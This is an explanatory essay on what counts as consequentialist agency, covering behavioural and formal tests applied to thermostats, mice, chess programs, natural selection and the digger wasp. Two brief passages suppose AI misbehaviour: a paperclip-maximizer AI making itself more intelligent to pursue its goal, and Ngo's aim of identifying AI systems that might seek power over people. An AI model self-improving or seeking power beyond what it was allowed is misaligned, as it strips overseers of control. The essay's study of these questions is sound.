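# What Counts as Agency: Tests for Consequentialist Planning in Animals, Brains and Machines

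## What a consequentialist agent is, and four tests for one

In the theory of agency, a consequentialist is a system that chooses its actions by predicting their results and preferring some results to others. This sense is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name, so a burglar planning a break-in is a consequentialist. Psychologists who study animals mean nearly the same thing by "goal-directed action", and machine-learning researchers use "model-based" choice for a closely related idea. Nobody doubts that people sometimes act this way, but nearly every other case is open to dispute, from thermostats to chatbots. In 2021, AI researchers spent part of a debate on whether cats qualify. Such disputes can last a long time when the two sides apply different tests without saying so.

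### The definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of the risks from AI, set out the definition in *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He illustrates it with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. People often infer that such a machine would make itself more intelligent if it could. This inference assumes that the machine can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, that it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself, that it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and that it outputs the action with the better forecast. A machine that lacked either the forecasts or the preference couldn't choose actions for their effect on the number of paperclips.

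The forecast gives each outcome *o* a probability P(*o* | *a*) if the system takes action *a*, the preference gives that outcome a utility U(*o*), and the system takes the action with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). Yudkowsky adds that a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose an action when forecasts are uncertain. Suppose a traveller would most like to reach the airport with time for lunch, would settle for just catching the flight, and would hate to miss it. A taxi is certain to get there just in time. The bus gives a nine-in-ten chance of lunch and a one-in-ten chance of missing the flight. If lunch is worth 10, just making it 8 and missing it 0, the bus scores 9 and the taxi 8, so the traveller should take the bus. If just making it is worth 9.5 instead, the taxi scores higher, although the ranking of outcomes is the same.

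The definition requires neither consciousness nor good forecasts. It applies subject by subject, so the same person can be a consequentialist about groceries but not about blinking. It excludes what Yudkowsky calls pseudo-consequentialists, whose behaviour fits a goal because past success shaped it, but who forecast nothing when they act.

One way to find good actions is backward chaining, which means starting from the outcome you want, finding what would bring it about, and repeating until you reach something you can do now. Suppose the power fails while someone is reading. Reading needs light, a candle would give light, the candle needs a match, and the matches are in the kitchen drawer, so she walks to the kitchen. The walk doesn't resemble reading, and she has a reason to make it only because of the chain. A consequentialist doesn't have to chain backward, though. In the Arbital entry,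 Yudkowsky counts a chess program as a consequentialist, and a chess program searches forwards, from its possible moves to the replies and the positions that follow.

That program is a consequentialist only about chess. Chess is a domain, a set of things and actions with its own regularities. Stored food and money are other domains. Yudkowsky's example of a plan that crosses domains starts with a chess move. The move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the tournament pays prize money, the money rents a car, the car goes to the supermarket, and the supermarket has milk. The plan is impractical, but any adult can follow it at first hearing. Skill at chess isn't enough to work out the later steps. The planner also has to know about prizes, car hire and shops, and has to see that a result in one domain, such as winning a tournament, can be used to start a plan in another. Yudkowsky regards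 this cross-domain planning as a critical aspect of human intelligence.

Machine-learning researchers make a related distinction between model-based and model-free choice. A model-based chooser keeps a record of where each action leads and how good each destination is, and uses both to decide what to do. In the example from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, a driver knows that a left turn leads to Cedar Street and how desirable Cedar Street is. A model-free chooser learns a score for each action in each situation by trial and error, so a model-free driver would have a good score for turning left here but no record of where the turn leads. If roadworks close Cedar Street, the model-based driver can choose a different turn on hearing the news, while the model-free driver has to make the bad turn, perhaps several times, before its score drops.

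A stored score is also a forecast in a sense, since *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* defines the value of a state as the total future reward a system can expect from it. But the score predicts only the amount of reward, not what will bring it, so it doesn't reflect the change when the thing that brought the reward goes bad. Model-free choice, which relies on these scores, therefore doesn't fit Yudkowsky's definition, while model-based choice does.

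### Four tests

The same-end test and the outcome test use only behaviour. The look-ahead test requires some information about the mechanism. The cross-domain test also uses behaviour, but scoring it requires knowing the system's history.

In the same-end test, an observer starts the system from different places, puts obstacles in its way and sees whether it still arrives at the same result. Yudkowsky uses a blender as an example in Alexander and Yudkowsky, the transcript of a chat with the blogger Scott Alexander. An ordinary blender may be very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending apples, and it fails the test because it can't fetch apples that somebody has moved. Suppose, however, that a blender spat out oranges, pushed itself off the kitchen counter, stuck wires into a socket to burn open the produce door, grabbed some apples and blended those, and did this repeatedly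 in different houses. Yudkowsky would then suspect some consequentialism in it, because such different starting points would be unlikely to lead to the same result unless something in the machine were selecting the paths that lead there.

Fixed machinery can pass an easy version of this test. When nineteenth-century physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. The frog's reflexes can explain this, because the acid keeps stinging and the spinal cord has more than one wiping reflex, but Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes took such facts as evidence that the movement had a purpose. The test is therefore more convincing when the obstacles are many and strange. Evolution or an engineer can provide for two or three detours, but hardly for a locked produce door in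 an unfamiliar house. The observer also has to name the goal in advance, since otherwise any outcome could be called the goal. And a real planner who has only one route open, or who changes her mind halfway, will fail the test.

The outcome test comes from experimental psychology. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, following the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, describes a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that result. An experimenter can therefore undermine either one and see whether the behaviour changes.

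Spoiling an outcome's value is called devaluation. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes an experiment in which people learned to push a vending machine one way for M&Ms and the other way for crackers. The experimenters then devalued one of the snacks, for instance by showing that cockroaches had got into the M&Ms. Someone who pushes to get the snack should switch direction immediately, without first having to receive the devalued one. Experimenters usually deliver no snacks during the test, because a subject who received them could learn a new habit from the results.

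The experimenter breaks the causal link by giving the reward whether or not the subject acts. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses the standard measure of that link, ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A), which is the probability of the outcome with the action minus its probability without the action. If pressing a lever brings food half the time and food never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.5. If food also comes half the time without a press, ΔP falls to zero. An animal that presses to get food should then stop, but one that presses from habit carries on because, as *The three principles of action* explains, the sight of the lever triggers the press without the animal evaluating what follows.

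A failed outcome test is hard to interpret. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that many devaluations are weak. In its example, smokers had a cigarette before the test, and cigarette cues still prompted them to work for tobacco. Regular smokers know that the craving will return, so it was sensible for them to earn cigarettes for later. The paper on obsessive-compulsive disorder also reports that what patients do can fail to match what they know about the results of their actions. Failure therefore shows at most that a forecast is not steering the behaviour, and the system may still have one. Passing requires only one stored link from an action to its result and an up-to-date value for that result, so it is not evidence of longer chains.

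The look-ahead test comes closest to the definition. The system must internally represent the results of actions it has not yet taken, and those representations must affect its choice. This can be called imagination, provided the word does not imply mental pictures. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes a controller that uses its model to simulate trajectories one at a time from its current state and find where each leads. A system with a bird's-eye model of a maze could plan a route this way, and *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* stresses that such a system can adapt to a new goal without more trial and error.

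A programmer can find the search in a chess program by reading its code. Planning is much harder to identify in brains and trained neural networks, because they might represent a future place without that representation affecting the choice. The best evidence comes from interfering with the representation and seeing the choice change. A table of stored moves fails this test however well it plays. So does a grandmaster playing a memorised opening, although someone, perhaps the grandmaster herself, originally used look-ahead to choose those moves. The test can also miss planning that the observer doesn't know how to decode. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has raised a version of this worry about definitions that require an agent to represent its objective "explicitly". It is far from clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

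A system passes the cross-domain test if it can join means and ends from domains that neither evolution nor training had joined for it. A person who reasons from the tournament to the milk passes, since none of her ancestors ever hired a car. The chess program fails completely, however well it plans within chess. AI researchers often measure "generality", which is necessary for passing this test but not sufficient. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade it from agents that specialise in one task to agents that can shift between different domains. A system that can both play chess and book cars has some generality in this sense, but it may never do one for the sake of the other.

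The clause about history is the weak part of this test. A system that has learned from much of what people have written has been exposed to many plans that cross domains, so an observer can rarely be certain that a given link is new to it. The boundaries between domains also depend partly on who defines them.

These tests will sometimes disagree. A commuter who drives to the office on her day off fails the outcome test that morning, but she may pass all four tests later that day. When the tests conflict, the look-ahead test is the best guide to whether a system is a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense, and the cross-domain test shows how broadly it can plan. The same-end and outcome tests provide evidence about the mechanism when nobody can inspect it directly.

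### Rival lists

Other writers want more from an agent than forecasts and a preference. Ngo treats goal-directed agency as a combination of six traits:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges those plans by the value of their outcomes.
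- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future make a difference to its choice.
- Coherence: its parts pull together behind the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change and does not just continue the old pattern.

Ngo treats each of the six traits as a matter of degree, so something can fall short of full agency in many ways. A calculator probably has none of them. A satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence, and people lose coherence whenever they are conflicted. Ngo also thinks people are not fully consequentialist, since they often follow rules regardless of the outcome. One reader replied that people are even less consequentialist than this suggests, given how much they do from habit, instinct and imitation.

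Ngo offers the list as a starting point and does not claim that it is complete. It largely reflects his purpose, which was to work out which AI systems might seek power over people. Scale matters a great deal for that question, but hardly at all for deciding whether a rat is planning its route to food. Much of the rest of the list matches the four tests. The look-ahead test covers planning and consequentialism together, and flexibility is close to the same-end test. Ngo's list differs in including self-awareness. A chess program has no model of itself as a thing in the world, which counts against it on his list but makes no difference to Yudkowsky's definition.

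People who build and evaluate AI agents have their own lists. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) sets three minimum requirements: the system must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep some representation of the environment's state between interactions. Simple chatbots and image classifiers don't meet them. Bent grades the systems that do on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory and state consistent over time). A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, and Bent places it at the lowest level for goals, one level higher for autonomy and temporal coherence, and weakest of all on learning.

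*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects ways of measuring these dimensions. One of them, a foresight scale by Chiappetta and Mahari, is close to the look-ahead test. It runs from 0, for purely reactive choices, through 2, for identifying the first-order outcomes of actions, to 4, for reliably forecasting several branches of what might happen. But the scale is part of what Chiappetta and Mahari call a "behavioral profile", so a high score is not direct evidence of the mechanism.

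Bent uses the word "agenticness" instead of "agency" to signal that the framework is a vocabulary for describing AI systems and makes no claim about the philosophical concept. That seems wise, because some of what the framework grades, most clearly autonomy, has little to do with planning. A chess program that waits for a human to approve every move looks just as far ahead as one that doesn't. *Active Inference* (2026) makes a related criticism of the tradition behind such lists, that autonomy and goal-directedness don't provide everything people want from a concept of agency.

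David Udell requires less cognition than Yudkowsky does. In *Consequentialists* he proposes that a consequentialist is whatever steadily accumulates resources. It needs an inventory for resources and reflexes that work together to fill it. An animal with one reflex to put things in its mouth and another to spit out whatever is there does not count, because it will not eat well. A rock does not count either, because it does nothing with a hundred-dollar bill placed on it, and anyone can take the bill. Udell considers it contrived to say that the rock pursues the goal of doing exactly what rocks do. Formal measures of agency try to make that judgement precise.

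Udell presents this as a distillation of Yudkowsky's idea, but his version drops forecasting. He allows that a consequentialist may become forward-thinking later, which means it need not start that way. One reader objected that top politicians accumulate a great deal of power without thinking in a notably consequentialist way, and that if only results count, the covid virus also qualifies, since it has infected billions of people and mutated around their vaccines. Udell conceded that the politicians were a problem for his model. Another reader complained that the proposal gives no insight into what kind of thinking produces the accumulation.

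These objections look right. Udell's proposal also has the opposite problem, since a woman who spends ten years carefully planning to give away her fortune has less after every step and foresees each loss. The proposal may well describe what tends to win out under natural selection or in a market, but it is a poor guide to whether the winner was planning anything.

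## A thermostat: formal measures of agency and the observer's part in them

A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees whether the room starts at 12 or 17, and does so again after an open window cools it. It therefore passes an easy version of the same-end test. An old-fashioned thermostat does this with a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes the heater's switch, and few people would call the strip a planner. Everybody agrees on how the device works, so any dispute over whether it is an agent must come from how people define agency.

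### The intentional stance

In *The intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's materials. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it works as its maker intended, and so expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants. If the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, Dennett counts the system as a believer in the full sense.

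The intentional stance does not help us predict how a stone falls. Newton's laws give the stone's curved path directly, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain the curve. The stance does help with a thermostat, which Dennett calls the simplest artefact that can sustain it. If we say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 17, we can predict that it will turn on the heater. Dennett asks only whether the stance predicts a system's behaviour, so he can count systems that forecast nothing as believers. His test is easier to meet than Yudkowsky's definition, but an observer can check it from outside the system.

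### Three formal measures

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then compares two kinds of explanation for them. A "device" explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation attributes a goal to the system and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes.

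The observer first gives each possible device rule a prior weight, multiplies it by the probability that the rule assigns to the recorded outputs, and adds up the results to get a total *D*. She then does the same for goals. This takes more work, because for each goal she has to find the best action in every situation, and she assumes that an agent takes a best action most of the time and errs otherwise. The second total is *G*. If she started out thinking that agent and device were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

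P(agent | record) = *G* / (*D* + *G*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small walled grid with four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were to reach one balloon or another. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which still allowed more than 10<sup>14</sup> rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to one. They favoured the agent explanation even more strongly when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there.

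Another path headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The observer strongly favored the agent explanation if she allowed for agents that change their minds, and the device explanation if she didn't.

For the thermostat, the device description is "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description is "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. Both also predict every click of the switch, so the odds between them depend only on their prior weights. Suppose the observer halves a description's prior weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, which is one of the schemes in the paper. If the agent description is one bit shorter, the odds are two to one that the thermostat is an agent, and watching it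 for longer won't change them.

The measure can also favour an agent explanation for something that doesn't look ahead. The paper's example is one component of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a network that proposes moves without searching through replies. A full mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, far longer than "it wants to win at Go".

The two descriptions of the thermostat make the same predictions only while the heater warms the room. If an engineer rewired it to cool the room instead, the description in terms of a rule would still predict that it turns on when the room is cold, while the description in terms of a goal would predict that it stays off. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses changes of this kind to define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected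 the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method may mistake the rock for an agent because it looks only at what a system actually does.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times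 out of four, left becomes the best choice. If the mouse finds out about the change and switches to left, its decision rule depends on how its actions work, which is what the definition requires.

Further interventions reveal the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes getting cheese independent of where the mouse stands, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm that changes one mechanism at a time, records which decision rules respond, and labels the variables in a causal diagram as decisions, goals or neither. They proved that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

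A thermostat fails this test. If the heater started cooling, the metal strip would still close the switch in a cold room, and the room would get colder. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have wired the switch the other way round had they known that the heater would cool. Kenton and colleagues treat most machine-learning systems the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally doesn't adapt. They think that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. This seems right for the thermostat, since an engineer once predicted that closing the switch would warm the room.

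This definition resembles the outcome test but is less strict about time, since it allows Kenton's mouse many trials to learn about the ice. A model-free learner that slowly revised its scores could therefore qualify as an agent without representing the outcomes of its actions.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. It draws on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour. The score measures how much better than chance the goal predicts that behaviour.

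The calculation needs a model of how something pursuing the goal would behave. To avoid assuming that only perfect performers have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence, and at each level they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it. For a single choice, this means that the probability of an action *a* in a situation *s* is proportional to exp(β × U(*a*, *s*)), where U is the expected utility of the action. The number β stands for competence. At zero all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The observer picks the β that best fits the behaviour. With *n* available actions, the score is the average of

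log<sub>2</sub> P<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) − log<sub>2</sub>(1/*n*).

Suppose a thermostat checks the room every few minutes, finds it too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and turns the heater on or off. The proposed goal is to move the temperature towards 20 degrees. If the thermostat is always right, the best-fitting model gives each of its actions a probability of 1, whose base-2 logarithm is 0. A coin flip would give each action a probability of one half, whose logarithm is −1, so the score is the difference, 1 bit. If the thermostat is right 95% of the time, the average logarithm is 0.95 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.95 + 0.05 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.05, or about −0.29, and the score is 0.71 bits.

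| How often the thermostat acts correctly | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 95% of the time | 0.71 |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Half the time, at random | 0 |
| Never | 1 |

The result in the last row is intended, because a thermostat wired backwards is just as predictable as a good one, and MacDermott and colleagues designed the score to reflect how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They note that one could make the score negative when performance is worse than chance. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so ten two-way choices can supply up to ten bits of evidence.

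A perfect score isn't evidence of look-ahead, because the formula uses only how often each action follows each situation. If the thermostat broke, a caretaker could do its job by watching the thermometer, predicting what the room would do with the heater on and with it off, and working the switch by hand. If she made no mistakes, she would score 1 bit, the same as the strip of metal. Some theorems show that an internal model of the world can be inferred from behaviour alone, but they require competence at many different goals, and a thermostat has only one. A low score doesn't rule out planning either, since the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

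### How any behaviour can be given a goal

Suppose the thermostat jams with the heater on. If its goal is 20 degrees, it acts correctly half the time and scores 0, but if its goal is to make the room as hot as possible, it scores a full bit. An observer who may choose the goal after seeing the behaviour can always make that behaviour optimal by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the system did in each situation and 0 to everything else. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. Udell called this way of choosing goals contrived, and a formal measure needs a rule that excludes it.

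A goal that values every outcome at zero also makes any behaviour optimal, because no action is better than any other. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have known this since the late 1990s. Such a goal doesn't raise MacDermott's score, because a system that is indifferent between all outcomes should act at random, and a prediction of random behaviour scores 0. A goal tailored to the system's behaviour does raise the score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the goal may refer to the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. They therefore exclude those actions from the goal, so a thermostat's goal can refer to the temperature but not the switch. The alternative is to penalise complicated goals, as Orseau's prior weights can.

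Neither remedy deals with the jammed thermostat, since "as hot as possible" is a simple goal and refers only to temperature. Orseau's method has an advantage here because it compares the goal with a rival explanation, "always on", which is at least as simple. MacDermott's score compares the goal only with chance, which anything that behaves regularly can easily beat.

One of MacDermott's own experiments shows that a search for the best-fitting goal can find the wrong one. In a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, the researchers computed the best possible policy for reaching a goal region, then enlarged the region from one square to four. The policy's score for its official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have succeeded as the region grew, which made success weaker evidence. But when the researchers used a neural network to search for the best-fitting goal,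 the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the goal it had been optimised for.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Some researchers conclude from problems like these that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They also hold that nobody can establish any of the four without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't dictate. They call these choices together a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one.

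The thermostat illustrates each choice. Its boundary could enclose the box on the wall, or the box and the heater together. Its goal depends on which principle the observer uses to exclude silly goals. It adapts if changing its output in response to temperature counts, but not if its rule has to change. As for the source of its actions, Kenton and colleagues say that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the real goal, their algorithm labels the goal's immediate causes as goals instead. More awkwardly, MacDermott and colleagues found that the algorithm detects an agent in one diagram of a mouse seeking cheese and none in another, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same causal model.

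These examples establish that an observer has to make choices. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is harder to accept. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference too, yet a driver can still be fined for speeding. Similarly, once the frame is fixed as the box on the wall and the test as a swapped heater, the thermostat fails for every observer. Some frames are more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to select them. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later.

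Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make the stronger claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that behavioural measures need a stated goal, and that behaviour rarely shows which of the endless versions of a goal is the right one. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or claim it for later.

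Experiments can settle some of these questions, such as whether a thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees or only its own metal strip. A lamp placed under the thermostat keeps the strip warm while the room goes cold, which shows that the thermostat controls only the strip's temperature. However, there will always be a finer distinction that nobody has tested, and Rajcic and Søgaard seem to be right on this point.

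Their other arguments are weaker. They describe a mouse looking for cheese where there is none, and another that falls into the same black hole whichever way it turns. In both cases wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so the measure can't distinguish it from pursuit of the goal. But MacDermott's score is 0 when actions make no difference to the outcome, which seems correct, because nothing either mouse does is evidence of what it wants. They also point out that the calculations become intractable when two mice respond to each other's choices. This is a serious practical limit, but a measure can be objective even if it is hard to compute.

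Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goal, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse, for example, may be searching for something yellow that happens to be cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights lacked the information. Anyone could presumably tell the two groups apart by running the networks on the tasks, so the weights did contain the information and the classifiers failed to extract it.

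Dennett had considered the worry decades earlier, in almost the same words. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, without thinking of people as having beliefs. If people are believers only for observers who find the idea useful, then belief is in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replied in *The intentional stance* that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective, the patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance and that support predictions. A woman catching a flight might take a taxi, a bus or a lift from a neighbour. These journeys have little in common physically, but the prediction that she will be at the airport by noon covers all of them, and anyone can check it.

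The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a condition for when such a pattern exists. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide food unites facts that would otherwise be unconnected. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because "the switch closes when the strip is cold" covers exactly the same cases as an explanation based on what the thermostat wants and thinks.

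Dennett's reply and Bennett's condition together answer the claim that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. An observer may need the intentional stance to notice a pattern, but whether there is a pattern that the mechanical description leaves out is a fact about the system. The reply and the condition don't answer the point about endless versions of a goal, because the same pattern will usually fit several versions.

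The look-ahead test depends less on the observer's choices. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the present temperature, and no part of it corresponds to how warm the room would be in an hour if the heater stayed off. The observer can't change this by describing the thermostat's goal differently, but can by counting the engineer as part of the system. A controller that simulated several heating schedules and chose the best would pass the test, but only for heating.

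### Measures that look inside

Some recent proposals try to reduce the observer's part by specifying what the mechanism must be like. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to Abel's view that it makes agency a property of the perspective instead of the system. They sort systems into three classes:

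- Class I systems react without memory. Apart from noise, anyone who knows how the system works can recover the input from the output.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so their response depends on the past, but the rule that produces the response is fixed.
- Class III systems have a rule that itself changes as a result of what the system has done. If T is the rule and R the response, then T<sub>*t*+1</sub> = G(T<sub>*t*</sub>, R<sub>*t*</sub>), where G describes how the rule adapts.

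Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though they allow that many are not. To illustrate the classes, they fed a regular wave into three simulated systems and plotted output against input. The Class I system traced two fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, kept tracing the same loop. A memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that slowly drifted.

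The paper puts the thermostat in Class I, which looks like a mistake. Its simulated thermostat switches on and off on a timetable unrelated to its input, so it is closer to a timer. A real thermostat's output is only "on" or "off", and nobody can recover the temperature from that. Many thermostats also have memory, because they switch on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so what they do at 20 depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The paper itself lists one kind of on/off thermostat under Class II. Either way, the thermostat falls short of Class III, so it isn't an agent on this proposal.

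The hierarchy improves on the behavioural measures in one respect, which is that an observer can't put a jammed thermostat into Class III just by thinking of a clever goal for it. But an observer still has to decide what counts as the input and the output, and the classes don't separate systems that forecast from systems that don't. The self-adjusting memristor is in Class III and forecasts nothing. A chess program that runs the same fixed search on every move looks many moves ahead, but it apparently falls short of Class III because its rule never changes.

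*Active Inference* comes closer to Yudkowsky's definition. It requires an agent to have beliefs about the state of the world, preferences among observations, and a model of what each action would lead to, and the agent's action must follow from all three. An observer who can inspect these parts can trace why the system acted as it did. In the worked example, an agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or first visit a cue, and it may find cheese or receive a shock. *Active Inference* alters the agent's internal model to produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency. It compares them by "empowerment", the amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about what it expects to observe next. With two actions, empowerment can't exceed 1 bit, the same ceiling as MacDermott's score, but it measures how much the agent could influence, not what it is trying to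 achieve. A strip of metal has no expectations about what it will observe, so it has no empowerment in this sense.

The researchers knew where to find the maze agent's beliefs and preferences because they had built them in. Nobody has that advantage with an animal's brain or a trained neural network.

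## Natural selection, wasps, bees and beavers: purposeful results without forecasts

A thermostat suits its purpose because an engineer predicted what its switch would do, but a spider's web does so without anyone having predicted anything. Natural selection, which produced the spider, is Yudkowsky's main example of a pseudo-consequentialist on Arbital. It has no model of the world, but it produces organisms that look designed for a future result.

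### How selection imitates foresight

Suppose one spider in a hundred spins a slightly tighter web than the others, and tight webs catch more flies, so their owners leave 5% more young. Suppose also young spiders inherit their mother's type of web. The ratio of tight webs to loose ones is then 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> / 99 after *n* generations, and it reaches 99 to 1 after about 190 generations. By then some spiders may have stickier thread, which can spread in the same way. After many such rounds, every part of the web seems to be there to catch flies.

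A spider's web has its form because earlier webs like it caught flies. Nothing in the process that produced it represents future flies. But as long as flies behave as they used to, the web will keep catching them, so an observer can predict a good deal about webs by asking what would catch a fly.

The difference becomes obvious when the environment changes, as in Yudkowsky's example of birth control. Sex often led to children among our ancestors, so selection favoured people who wanted sex. Contraception breaks that link, but the desire remains because our genes reflect what led to children in the past. Selection may respond if people who dislike contraceptives leave more descendants, but that would take generations. A couple who use contraception are consequentialists in the full sense, because they forecast that sex could lead to pregnancy and prefer to avoid it.

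In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why selection didn't produce people who care only about leaving descendants. Such people would eat because they had worked out that they needed food to reproduce, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of reproducing. He thinks such people are possible in principle, and he explains their absence by comparing selection with a learning brain.

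Selection is far slower. Even a simple improvement takes hundreds of generations to spread, and complicated machinery takes thousands or millions. No nut tree lives that long, so genes can't store its location, and a squirrel needs a brain that can learn where the nuts are. But selection can act on longer chains of consequences. A squirrel that eats a nut in autumn stores some of it as fat, burns the fat in winter, survives to mate and has young. Selection can favour a taste for nuts because of this whole chain, without anyone imagining the steps, since it works through what actually happens. Yudkowsky doubts that any animal except a human could work the chain out, although he grants that chimpanzees can plan through a few locked boxes. Even humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries.

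A brain can't learn directly from reproductive success either, because the results come too late. A bird couldn't learn to fly by seeing which wingbeats led to more eggs. Selection therefore favoured brains with rewards that come soon after an action and that usually went with reproduction, such as the taste of fat. Animals then only had to learn by trial and error which actions brought those rewards. When our ancestors became able to plan across domains, they planned how to get the same rewards. Replacing them all with one desire for descendants would have meant rebuilding the brain at once, which selection can't do. Yudkowsky's account is an argument rather than an experiment, but it does explain why humans invented things like biscuits and condoms, which provide these rewards even when this doesn't lead to more descendants.

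### The digger wasp

The digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. In a version of the story that the engineer Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, and once did this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

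Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who in 1879 reported forty repetitions by one wasp. But Fabre also tried the trick on another colony of the same species, and after two or three moves those wasps began to drag their crickets straight in. At a third site the trick worked every time. Fabre treated the persistent wasps as the normal case, which suited his belief that God had created each species with its behaviour. The book from which Wooldridge probably took the story also reports, in the same paragraph, a different result that he left out. George and Elizabeth Peckham, working in America, found that their wasp stopped going back inside after about four moves on two days and seven on another.

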